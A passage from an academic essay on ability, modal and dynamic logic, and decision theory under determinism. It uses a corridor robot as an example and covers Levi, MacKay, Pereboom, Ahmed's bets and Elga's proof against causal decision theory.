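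The box alone doesn't show that an agent can guarantee p, because [a]p is also true when the agent can't do a. At Left, [forward]Store is true simply because no *forward* arrow leaves Left. Planners therefore use ⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ [a]p. The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, so ⟨a⟩⊤ means that the agent can do a. An agent can guarantee p in one step if some action meets this condition, which is Brown's pattern of "some action, every outcome".

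When a plan has more than one step, its diamond and box formulas can both be true even though the plan may fail partway. In an example from Bolander and colleagues, a friend gives you a lift from home and, depending on the traffic, drops you at the train station or at a nearby bus station. You can take a tram to work from the train station but not from the bus station. The diamond formula for "ride, then tram" is true because the plan can get you to work. The box formula is also true because every completed execution ends at work, and you never complete the plan if your friend drops you at the bus station.

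We have to apply the test at every step instead. Wherever the ride ends, the next action must be possible there and lead to the goal. "Ride, then tram" fails this test. "Ride, then cab" passes, as does a plan that checks where you are and takes the bus from the bus station or the tram from the train station. Bolander and colleagues add an operator for such guarantees and show how to translate policies into programs and back, if some sentence distinguishes the possible outcomes of each action.

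Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish plans that have some chance of reaching the goal (weak), plans that guarantee it (strong), and plans that reach it by trial and error (strong cyclic). The storeroom door separates them:

| What *forward* does at Right | Weak plan for Store | Strong cyclic plan | Strong plan |
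|---|---|---|---|
| Always leads to Store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leads to Store or back to Right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leads to Store or jams the door for good | Yes | No | No |

In the second row, the robot can keep pushing. It always has a chance of getting in, but the model allows the door to stick every time. Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *AI Planning*, exclude this possibility from strong plans by requiring that a plan never lead back to an earlier state.

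The states from which a strong plan exists also form a least fixed point. We start with the goal and keep adding any state where the agent can carry out an action whose outcomes all lie in the set. Store can be reached from three states, but if the door may stick, the set for Store contains only Store, because *forward* may lead back to Right, which isn't in the set.

Yudkowsky's rule for labelling a state reachable refers to the "reliable consequences" of an action, which suggests the stricter notion. But a forward search that labelled single states and counted only reliable outcomes would not label either station reachable by the lift, because neither is a reliable outcome of the ride. It would therefore miss the guaranteed plan of taking the lift and then a cab.

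### The charge in "Against Modal Logics"

Yudkowsky followed his account of the label with another essay. *Against Modal Logics* argues that philosophers use such logics to avoid the hard part of the problem. Someone sets out to analyse "could" and ends up with "the set of realizable worlds" that follow from a starting state under the laws of physics. "Realizable" is as puzzling as "could", but the symbols around it make the definition look rigorous. He thinks a philosopher who uses a basic symbol for "possible" is relying on an algorithm in their own brain that they haven't described.

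Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI, and he had only actual parts to build it from, not possible ones. He thought that if an AI reasons about possibility, this must be because attaching a label at certain points helps it deal with the one real world. A reader objected that Kripke had made possible worlds unmysterious, since they are only states of information. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't write the program until he knew how a machine would represent them.

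The charge fits the theories of ability that take a list of available actions for granted, but the philosophers who proposed them openly admit this, so it would be unfair to say that their symbols disguise the gap. One sympathetic critic of the essay thought that philosophers in general know that such gaps exist but can't agree on what would count as filling one. He suspected that only a working AI would settle the matter.

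In a later discussion, another reader replied that modal logic describes how possibility and necessity behave and was never meant to explain possibility. The reader added that any algorithm that explains them has to satisfy the axioms of modal logic. That claim is too general, because different modal logics have different axioms. Kenny rejected axiom T for ability, and an explanation of ability might show that he was right.

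The reply is much better once we know which notion the algorithm computes. If actions are deterministic and we also label the starting state, Yudkowsky's labelling rule again computes a least fixed point, this time forwards. The finished labels satisfy T, since every state can reach itself in zero steps, and they are transitive, so his algorithm is a model of the kind of logic he was attacking.

The logic also gives us a standard for judging the search. After one round, the set of labelled states is too small, because the rule would still add Store to it. If a door is bricked up and the old labels remain, the set is too large. We can call both sets wrong only because we have a definition of the right one that doesn't depend on what the program does. Hoare and Pratt wanted a logic of programs for making this kind of judgment.

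Someone in the same discussion objected that Yudkowsky's argument would work equally well against probability theory. The axioms of probability don't determine how likely rain is, just as the axioms of modal logic don't determine which worlds are accessible, and few people would call probability theory an evasion for that reason. The objector granted that probability theory might have more useful theorems. Yudkowsky could also point to a difference he mentions in the essay. He credits Bayesianism with showing that quantitative uncertainty has a *unique* structure, whereas there are many modal logics.

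One of his critics compared this variety to non-Euclidean geometry, where different axioms suit different spaces. That seems right, and dynamic logic leaves less room for choice than "proliferate" suggests. A graph and its simple facts determine the truth value of every formula. Segerberg also proposed a short list of axioms and rules from which we can derive every formula true in all graphs, and in 1978 Rohit Parikh published what was probably the first correct proof that they suffice.

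Yudkowsky is right that a diamond explains nothing until somebody supplies its accessibility relation, though his critics are right that this is no objection to the logic. The robot's program supplies the relation for ⟨move∗⟩ by following arrows stored in its memory, which a computer can do without any prior grasp of possibility. De Giacomo, in *µ-calculus*, describes the modalities as denoting "the capability of performing certain actions". Yudkowsky's complaint would apply to an explanation that stopped there, because capability is what we were trying to understand.

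The search can't compute anything without the individual arrows, and neither the formula ⟨left⟩Left nor the labelling rule explains what makes the *left* arrow correct when the robot will never send that command. Yudkowsky cites Pearl's work as the kind of knowledge AI researchers need. Pearl's interventions let us calculate where an unsent command would lead, but only from a causal model that somebody has already supplied.

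## Whether an agent must be ignorant of its choice while it decides

The robot's search starts from two commands, "go left" and "go right", which its program treats as available by stipulation. They might instead count as available because the robot doesn't yet know which it will choose. Suppose an action is an option for an agent if and only if the agent has not yet ruled out that it will take that action. The accessible worlds are then the ones compatible with what the agent knows, and there can be several of these even if the past and the laws allow only one. The robot has two options before it compares its readings, because it doesn't know which way it will go, and only one once it has finished.

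The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *"Could" doesn't apply after-the-fact*, holds that "could" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, both in "It could rain tomorrow" and in "I could punch him". On this view, once the speaker has seen what happened or has made up her mind, the word no longer applies, and the only things that could have happened are the things that did.

If ignorance is what makes an action an option, no agent can choose between actions while knowing which one it will take. It should also follow that an agent can do whatever it hasn't ruled out. Both claims are doubtful, though philosophers have written more about the first.

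### Levi's bet

The American philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong version of it. On the weak version, someone choosing among several actions has to regard each as a serious possibility, which means that nothing she fully believes rules it out. On the strong version, she shouldn't assign them probabilities either, so she shouldn't even think it 70% likely that she will choose a particular one. She may still be certain that she will do exactly one of them, and she may predict how she will choose in later decisions.

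Levi's argument for the strong version begins with a bet. Suppose someone offers the corridor robot a bet that pays 2 units of charge if it goes right, at a price of P units. The robot now has four combinations to compare:

| | Accept the bet | Decline the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 3 + 2 − P | 3 |
| Go left | 1 − P | 1 |

Going right and accepting is at least as good as anything else if P is no more than 2, so the robot should be willing to pay as much as the whole prize. If an agent's probabilities are the rates at which it will bet, the robot must be certain that it will go right. But then, by the weak version, going left isn't an option. The same reasoning would reduce any agent's options to the ones it ranks highest, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi doesn't think this is contradictory, but he thinks it makes the principles pointless. He therefore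 rejects the assumption that the agent assigns probabilities to its options.

Levi first gave the argument in 1989. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz objects to it, pointing out that being willing to go right and take the bet is different from being willing to take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Levi replies in his 2007 paper that if "go right and accept" is really an option, choosing it carries out both parts, which leaves no room for doubt about the turn. On his view, someone who assesses the bet by itself has stopped treating the turn as up to her.

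Rabinowicz expected this reply and conceded part of it. Offering an agent a bet on an action gives the agent a new motive to perform it, which changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. He concludes that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist. That seems right, because a measurement can change a quantity that existed before it, as when a cold thermometer cools a small amount of hot water.

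He also designs an arrangement that avoids the problem. The agent agrees to a price C for a bet on the action with prize S, and the other party then decides whether the agent has to buy the bet or sell it. If the agent has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives it no motive to take the action or avoid it. If p is the agent's probability for the action, the expected gain is pS − C from buying and C − pS from selling. One of these is negative unless both are zero, so an agent that guards against the worse case will agree only if p = C/S. If it agrees to a price of 7 for a prize of 10, its probability is 70%.

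Levi's ally Wolfgang Spohn argues more simply that these probabilities have no use, because a decision maker picks the act she likes best however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that uselessness would be no reason to discard a belief one still has evidence for. He adds that the probabilities can be useful, since an agent in a hurry may sensibly spend less time on an unattractive action that it is unlikely to choose anyway. They also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts such choices well, is waiting in one of them. As the man inclines towards Aleppo, Death is more likely to be there, so Damascus looks better, but as he then inclines towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

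*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) also rebuts the main arguments for Levi's thesis. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price try to find a valid core in the thesis and trace some of the disagreement to terminology, including different uses of "credence". Only the weak version matters for a theory of options, because a robot that is 99% confident it will go right hasn't ruled out going left. Rabinowicz grants Levi the weak version for the sake of argument, but calls it controversial to limit an agent's options in this way.

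### Deciding and finding out

The decision theorist James Joyce thinks that agents need beliefs about their own acts. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he argues that such beliefs help to cause an act, though they don't justify it. When someone decides to order coffee, she comes to believe that she will, and this belief helps cause her to order it. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. Even if the person ordering coffee has ordered tea every day for a year, her decision is new evidence about what she will do, and it can outweigh the evidence from her past orders.

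On Joyce's account, an agent may have beliefs about its choice before the choice is final, and can revise them as it deliberates. Certainty based on the agent's record is a harder case, because it seems to leave the agent nothing to decide.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a student in a psychology experiment. Neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts and behaviour, and tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will walk, but she hasn't decided to. Prediction and decision both give her a view of her future, but she bases a prediction on evidence about what will happen and a decision on her reasons for acting. Finding out what she will do is therefore different from deciding what to do, although dkl9's account treats a decision as another thing a person observes.

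### A prediction handed to the chooser

Suppose the neuroscientists could predict the walk but not cause it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argues in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* that no such prediction could bind the person who reads it. He imagines that you are about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knows the complete state of your brain works out that you will choose porridge, and hands you a note of his prediction. Reading the note changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state from which he calculated. If he tries to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. MacKay therefore calls the note "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

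A sneeze is different, because once it is far enough along, you can't prevent it even if you read a prediction of it. MacKay uses this contrast to separate voluntary acts from involuntary ones, and thinks it holds even if the brain is completely deterministic. He accepts that an observer who kept quiet might be able to predict your breakfast perfectly. But he argues in *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) that you would be wrong to believe this prediction, so it isn't simply the truth, which anyone would be right to believe. He calls the outcome "logically indeterminate" for you.

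The observer's calculation need not go on for ever, though. With two dishes and two possible notes, there are only four ways a reader could respond:

| The reader's habit | Choice after "porridge" | Choice after "prunes" | Notes that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses porridge | Porridge | Porridge | "Porridge" |
| Always chooses prunes | Prunes | Prunes | "Prunes" |
| Does what the note says | Porridge | Prunes | Both |
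| Defies the note | Prunes | Porridge | Neither |

An observer who knows how a reader responds to notes can write one that correctly predicts her choice, unless she defies whatever the note says. Someone who loathes prunes will choose porridge whatever she reads, and her choice is still voluntary. MacKay saw that a scientist can work out how a report on your breathing will affect it, and so write a report that will be correct after you have read it. He thought this couldn't be done for the part of the brain that takes in the report. He may be right about a complete description of that part, but a note that says "porridge" can predict the choice without completely describing anything in the brain.

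MacKay could reply that the woman who loathes prunes still had the power to defy the note. But that power is an ability to do otherwise, and a theory that explains an agent's options by its ignorance can't presuppose that ability.

### The program that does the opposite

It is easy to build a machine that defies its note. Suppose a technician replaces the corridor robot's program with this one:

1. Read a prediction of your output, either "left" or "right".
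2. If the prediction is "right", output "left".
3. If the prediction is "left", output "right".

This is a diagonal argument in the form of a program. Such arguments get their name from Georg Cantor's method of constructing a row of digits that differs from every row in a list. The program's output differs from whatever prediction it reads, so no predictor can be right about the program if the program reads the prediction before it acts. More information or a faster computer would not help the predictor.

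Outsiders may still be able to predict the robot. Suppose the predictor always prints "right" when it can't find a correct answer. A technician who knows this can work out that the robot will read "right" and go left, and she can write "left" in a notebook that the robot never sees. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers the claim that a free agent whose choices involve no randomness may be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent. Its example is Bob, who defies a machine that shows him its prediction. The example supports the claim for predictions that Bob sees, but not for predictions kept from the agent, such as the one in the technician's notebook.

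The program is also consistent with determinism. Every step in the corridor follows from the one before, including the printing of a false prediction. The argument rules out only a device whose printed word always matches the output of a program designed to mismatch it. Izolda Takács infers from a paradox of this kind that determinism is "internally self-contradictory", but the inference fails because determinism doesn't imply that such a device can exist.

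The prediction could also come from inside the robot. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a blog post that its author no longer endorsed when publishing it, describes a hypothetical subroutine that predicts a decision program's output and reports it to the program in advance. If the program then does something else, the subroutine was wrong. The post concludes that no such subroutine can exist for decision programs in general, and that "couldness" is a program's inability to know its choice in this way.

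The argument shows that some programs can't correctly foresee their choices, but not that none can. As the post acknowledges, a program can foresee its choice if it calls the subroutine and then takes the action the subroutine returns. The robot's original program, which is hardly more complicated, could run the comparison once to get a forecast and again to get a command, and the two would agree. One might object that the first comparison was already the decision, but the forecast could instead come from a table supplied by the manufacturer.

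The post also appeals to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A method that could always work out a program's choice would settle that question too. But a commenter on the post pointed out that many particular programs are still easy to analyse, and that the program "running you" might be one of them. The corridor robot's program, for example, stops after one comparison. For agents that choose by proof, a designer can make it harder for the program to predict its own action by having it act differently from any prediction it proves.

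The physicist Seth Lloyd (2012) gave a more careful account of this kind in *A Turing Test for Free Will*. He uses Turing's result to argue that a decider can't in general know beforehand what it will decide. He also argues that no general method can always predict decisions in less time than it takes to make them. So an agent that reasons about itself will often have to go through its deliberation to learn the outcome, and Lloyd thinks this explains why such agents regard themselves as free. This is a plausible account of the impression of freedom. But his results concern deciders in general, so they don't show that the corridor robot can't know its own choice in advance. And even if a robot can't foresee whether it will send the left command, that has no bearing on whether the left door is open.

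### Two doors, one of them locked

An example in van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* separates ignorance from ability. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and that the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. He hasn't ruled out leaving by either door, yet he can leave by only one. If options were whatever the agent had not ruled out, leaving by the locked door would be one of his options, even though he couldn't do it whatever he decided.

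Van Inwagen asks the reader to imagine this man deliberating about which door to leave by. He can deliberate about which door to try, but leaving by the one he picks isn't up to him. Van Inwagen concludes that nobody can deliberate between actions without believing that each is possible for them. If he is right, someone who thinks determinism makes all but one of her options impossible contradicts herself every time she deliberates.

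Tomis Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (1986) gives a less demanding account of what a deliberator presumes. She has to presume that she would perform each action if and only if she chose to, and that her beliefs don't settle whether she will perform it. A determinist can presume both. She believes that some facts about the past and the laws exclude all but one of her actions, but she doesn't know which facts or which action they leave.

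The robot causes a difficulty for the part about belief, because it isn't clear whether readings that it holds in memory but hasn't yet compared already "settle" what it will do. Derk Pereboom (2008), in *A Compatibilist Account of the Epistemic Conditions on Rational Deliberation*, words his conditions in a way that deals with this:

- **Openness.** The agent is not certain that she will do the action, or that she won't. Doing it is consistent with everything she currently treats as settled or, if it isn't, she doesn't believe that it isn't.
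- **Efficacy.** She believes that if she judged the action best as a result of deliberating, she would normally do it on that basis.

The robot passes the openness test until it finishes the comparison, because until then it hasn't noticed that its program and readings rule out going left. The man with two doors also passes it, but he fails the efficacy test because he thinks that if he judged it best to leave by the left door, he might find it locked.

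Pereboom's conditions answer van Inwagen's charge that a determinist who deliberates has contradictory beliefs. They don't establish that she is able to do otherwise, and Pereboom thinks determinism would rule out the free will needed for moral responsibility. The conditions concern only what an agent believes, so if the left door has jammed since the robot last checked, the robot meets both conditions and still can't get in.

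### The official who knows she will refuse

Suppose a contractor offers an official an envelope of cash. She has refused every bribe in thirty years and is certain that she will refuse this one. She could still take it, since it is within reach and she is physically able to pick it up. She can naturally say "I could take it, but I won't," and it would be strange to tell her that her honesty makes "I could take it" false. Her case differs from that of Larry, whose phobia stops him from taking a piece of red candy, because she would take the envelope if that were the only way to save a hostage.

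On the proposal that options are actions not yet ruled out, taking the envelope isn't an option for her. Levi would agree that it isn't feasible, but he allows that an agent may be sure she won't perform an action and still believe it is in her causal power. He is describing which actions are still candidates in her deliberation. He may be right that taking the envelope isn't one of them, but that doesn't show that she is unable to take it. Pereboom's openness is also a condition on deliberating, so it gives no reason to deny that she could take it.

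dkl9 goes further, and says that if you did not punch someone, you could not have. He asks what distinguishes a thing that could have happened but didn't from a thing that couldn't have, apart from the speaker's incomplete information. A locked door is one answer. After the robot has gone right, a technician knows exactly what it did, and she still has a reason to ask whether the left command would have taken it into the left room. If the door was locked, she needs to call a locksmith.

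Knowing one's own dispositions can also improve a decision. The robot that never went through two doors in a row, for example, would have planned better if it had known this about itself. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the objections to using such predictions don't justify a blanket ban, but also that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow keep some authority over people who fall short of them. A gambler who expects to waste his wages may be wise to hand them to his wife, but the advice to stop gambling still applies to him.

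### What a search does with a forecast

Suppose the original robot starts its search with a correct note in its memory: "With readings of 1 and 3, you will go right." The robot can still compare the rooms as usual without using the note, even though it knows its choice from the start.

The note does harm if the program deletes any command that the note says it won't send. If the note says "right", the program deletes "go left" and goes right without comparing anything. If the note says "left", the program deletes "go right", drives to the left room and gains 1 unit instead of 3. The note then comes true, although the robot would never have gone left without it. Either note would come true, just as it would for the reader who does what the note says.

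Levi's weak thesis is good advice for the designer of such a program, but she can follow it without keeping the robot ignorant of its choice. She only has to prevent forecasts of the present choice from removing commands before the program compares them. In an ordinary search, uncertainty about the output is also a reason to continue, because further comparison may change what the program does. Once the best command is known, the program can stop.

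Neither function of openness gives the program its list of commands or the outcome of each. A robot that has never considered the left command hasn't ruled it out, but its search will not evaluate it. A robot that knows for certain that it will go right still needs to know how much charge it would have gained on the left to judge whether its program chose well.

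## Supposing another action when the laws and the past rule it out

To work out how much charge the robot would have gained on the left, we have to suppose that it went left. Under determinism, the past and the laws together entail that it went right, so we can't suppose this while holding both fixed. In *Decision-making under determinism*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why this is a problem for anyone making a decision. When we compare two actions, we want to hold fixed whatever our choice doesn't cause, and our choice causes neither the past nor the laws.

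### Three ways to suppose a left turn

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, holds the past fixed and allows the laws to be broken. In one example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But someone could argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument. He thinks that special contexts allow such arguments, but that we ordinarily treat the past as independent of what we suppose about the present.

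For ordinary cases, he says we keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, make the smallest change that lets the event happen, and then let the actual laws take over. Under determinism, that change is the small miracle in his reply to the consequence argument. It has to come slightly before the event to avoid sudden jumps. For example, if a match is lying a foot from the striking surface, it would have to move a foot in no time to be struck at that instant. In the robot's case, the change is a digit flipping during the comparison, and the robot then turns left into a room that still holds 1 unit.

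Jonathan Bennett discusses a problem for this approach in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*. If Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a war. But once we allow a miracle to make him press it, another small change could stop the signal, and the resulting peaceful world would be much more like ours. Bennett points out that banning miracles would solve the problem. Lewis solved it by giving heavy weight to exact matches with actual history and hardly any to approximate resemblance.

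A second approach keeps the laws and allows no miracles, so the past has to differ all the way back, though perhaps only microscopically. We have to choose these differences carefully. In one lawful history, a stray particle has always been on course to flip a digit in the robot's memory, and the left room still holds 1 unit. In another, somebody has put 4 units in the left room. The robot goes left in both, but we can use only the first to work out what a left turn would have gained with the charges as they were.

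The third approach uses conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals. The robot calculates how likely each gain is *given* that it goes left, so it treats the turn as evidence. If it is certain of both readings, a left turn indicates a malfunction and a gain of 1 unit. If it is also certain that it will go right, the calculation fails because it requires dividing by the probability of going left, which is zero.

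As long as the robot is sure of its readings but not of its choice, all three methods give the left turn a value of 1 unit. Philosophers have had to devise unusual bets to make the methods give different values.

### Betting on the past

In causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would bring about, and most versions use counterfactuals like Lewis's. Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities instead. Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two theories disagree. You may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a reliable oracle predicted your choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

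Kment calculates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that, for someone who is 99% confident in the prediction, taking one box has an evidential value of $990,000 and taking both has an evidential value of $11,000. But your choice can't alter what is in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, you will have $1,000 more if you take both. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both.

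Arif Ahmed devised another case, in which he thinks the causal theory is plainly wrong. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism and has to choose between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P states that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. The payoffs are:

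| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

On Lewis's approach, the remote past would have been the same whichever way she moved her hand, so P has the same probability on both suppositions. If we call this probability c, the causal values in dollars are:

- Bet 1: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1
- Bet 2: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

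Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever c is, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The evidential value is therefore −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so evidential decision theory recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed points out that a bookmaker could take a dollar from anyone who chose Bet 1, as often as they were willing to play. Suzie could win the $10 only if she raised her hand even though the past and the laws determined that she would lower it. So Bet 1 is in effect a bet that a law of nature will fail, and she is certain that none will.

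A defender of the causal theory may say that this is only Newcomb's problem with an infallible oracle, where many philosophers would still take both boxes. Ahmed replies that everyone he has tried the example on prefers Bet 2, including the causal theorists, though this evidence is informal because he asked people in seminars and pubs. His better reply is that Newcomb's problem with an infallible oracle requires belief in a supernatural predictor, while Suzie needs only to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do.

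Giving up determinism wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that chancy laws require Suzie to be 20% confident of winning if she takes Bet 1 and 80% confident if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 or loses $1, and Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3. She should expect to lose 20 cents on average with Bet 1 and gain 20 cents with Bet 2. But Bet 1 pays $2 more than Bet 2 for any state of the past, so the causal theory still recommends it.

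### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's second case concerns the laws of nature. In Elga's version (*Confession of a causal decision theorist*, 2021), you think it more likely than not that a particular deterministic theory states those laws. Somebody asks whether the theory is true, and you want only to answer truly. Suppose you are 90% confident in the theory, and your answer is no evidence about whether it is true. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, the evidential value of "yes" is 0.9 and that of "no" is 0.1.

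Supposing a small miracle produces a different result. If the theory is true, the past determines your answer, and you could have given the other answer only if the theory had failed.

| If the theory is true | The past determines "yes" | The past determines "no" |
|---|---|---|
| You say "yes" | The theory holds: 1 | The theory would fail: 0 |
| You say "no" | The theory would fail: 1 | The theory holds: 0 |

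The two answers are equally good in each column. Suppose also that if the theory is false, it would be false whatever you said. Then "no" is better in that case, which has a 10% probability, so the causal value of "no" is higher by 0.1. Under causal decision theory with small miracles, you should therefore deny a theory that you are 90% sure is true. Kment proves that, in general, whenever "yes" would be a true answer, "no" would have been true as well.

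If we keep the laws and let the past differ, the causal theory gives the recommended advice in both cases. But Kment has a third bet for that approach, with the same payoffs as Suzie's. The proposition is now that the laws, together with the state the universe was *actually* in at noon yesterday, necessitate that she doesn't raise her arm. Supposing a different past doesn't change which state was actual, and this approach never changes the laws, so the proposition has the same probability on both suppositions. The causal theory again prefers the losing bet by $9.

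Elga shows why changing the rule for counterfactuals won't help. Let D be the deterministic theory, and let H state that the condition of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. Suppose you are 90% confident of D and want your confidence in both D and H to stay the same whichever action you suppose. If you suppose that you raise your hand and D stays at 90%, H must be at least 90% likely, because D and a raised hand entail H. If you suppose that you lower it and D stays at 90%, H can be at most 10% likely. So your confidence in D or H has to change under at least one of these suppositions.

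He also proves something stronger by using two problems. In the first, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by lowering it. In the second, you care a great deal about H being true and slightly prefer to lower your hand. The right choice in the first seems to be to raise it. In the second, a causal theorist should lower it, since you have no influence over H. Any theory that values an action by what to expect on the supposition that you perform it has to give probabilities to these combinations:

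| Supposition | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| You lower your hand | 0 | d | e | f |

For the theory to recommend raising your hand in the first problem, a must be greater than d + f, since a is the probability of endorsing a truth and d + f is the probability of denying a falsehood. For it to recommend lowering your hand in the second, however slight your preference for doing so, a + b must be no greater than d. The first condition implies that a is more than d and the second implies that a is at most d, so no theory of this kind can meet both, whether its suppositions use miracles, altered pasts or conditional probabilities.

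Elga, a causal decision theorist himself, finds both recommendations attractive and doesn't say which assumption to drop.

### Leaving out the unlawful outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep small miracles but stop some of them from affecting a decision. Their "selective" theory has three steps:

1. Delete every combination of an action and a state of the world that the agent is certain would break a law.
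2. For each action, rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the causal value of each action from what is left.

In Suzie's case, the first step deletes winning $10 and losing $10. Bet 1 is then worth −1 and Bet 2 worth 1, so she should take Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible oracle, no combination is certain to break a law, so under the theory the agent should still take both boxes. Ordinary decisions don't change either. Someone who believes in determinism knows that some outcomes she is considering would break a law, but she doesn't know which, so she deletes none.

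The theory has more trouble when an agent is nearly certain. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that the past and the laws determine her choice in the way described. If only certainty justifies deleting an outcome, all four outcomes return and the theory recommends Bet 1, although she can still expect to lose almost every time. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit themselves on this case, but they suggest that a small loss of confidence can matter because winning the $10 has gone from impossible to possible. A threshold below certainty would only move the sudden change to another figure that is hard to justify.

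Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that the selective theory deals with Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it can recommend two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. The selective theory also isn't meant to handle the bet on the laws by itself. Williamson and Sandgren propose two repairs for that bet in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. One adds impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals. The other describes the decision in terms that refer to the actual laws even when we consider other worlds. Elga thinks both repairs give up fairly basic assumptions and need new foundations.

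Kment combines evidential and causal decision theory. An agent should evaluate its actions evidentially on the assumption that facts it doesn't affect determine its choice, and causally on the assumption that they don't. It then averages the two results, weighting them according to how likely it thinks each assumption is. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, so she should reason evidentially and take Bet 2. By the same rule, someone certain of determinism should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with causal decision theory in some Newcomb cases, and he rejects the general principle that an action is better if it does better whatever the unaffected facts are.

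### Dependence without causation

Another reply separates counterfactual dependence from causation. Hedden (2022) says in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that if determinism is true, either the laws or the past depend counterfactually on what we do, though we can't cause either to be different. He thinks a decision should follow the counterfactuals. Schwarz notes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that a counterfactual theory which lets the past vary gives the advice Ahmed wants, but that Ahmed objects to basing decisions on non-causal dependence. Hedden's distinction seems right, since Lewis relied on it when he denied that anyone can cause a law to fail. But it doesn't determine whether the laws or the past should vary, and Kment's third bet and Elga's proof apply whichever we choose.

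If no single rule works, perhaps the rule should vary with the decision. McNamara takes this approach in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, where what we hold fixed depends partly on context. An agent could then hold the laws fixed when it bets on the laws and the past fixed when it bets on the past. Elga mentions a proposal of this kind and says it needs a general account of which rule applies when, especially for decisions that combine both bets. A designer would have to supply that account before a program could use the theory.

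Fusco challenges a different assumption in Elga's proof, that a causal theorist must start from the same probabilities in both problems and revise them only by counterfactual supposition. She treats the laws as predictors and relies on the fact that an agent's probabilities may change as it becomes surer of its choice. In Suzie's original case, though, such changes can't change the causal advice, because Bet 1 is better by $9 at every value of c.

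Gallow also applies his theory to Ahmed's objections. On this theory, a different choice would have left both the laws and the initial conditions intact. Under determinism, no possible world combines a different choice with the same laws and initial conditions, so his counterfactuals can't be about a single closest possible world.

### Is there a choice to make?

Some causal theorists answer that Suzie faces no real decision, so their theory can't give her bad advice. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent in such a case can't consistently think that both actions are open. But a believer in determinism never thinks that more than one action is compatible with the past and the laws. Sandgren and Williamson reply that, by Sobel's reasoning, none of her choices would be real decisions, and that a compatibilist should reject this reasoning. Ahmed similarly claims in *Causal Decision Theory*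 (2013) that causal theorists can avoid the problem that his bet on the laws raises only by changing their theory in a way that entails incompatibilism.

James Joyce's version of the reply is more careful, because it depends on how we describe the states of the world. If the states are "rain" and "no rain", taking an umbrella is a genuine decision. If each state also specifies whether the past and the laws make you take the umbrella, you can only find out which state you are in. We can use the simpler description for the umbrella, but Suzie's winnings depend on what the past determines, so her states have to include it. On Joyce's view, she is therefore finding out which state she is in rather than making a decision.

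Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each state rules out just one of three actions:

| | State 1 rules out A | State 2 rules out B | State 3 rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Action B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Action C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

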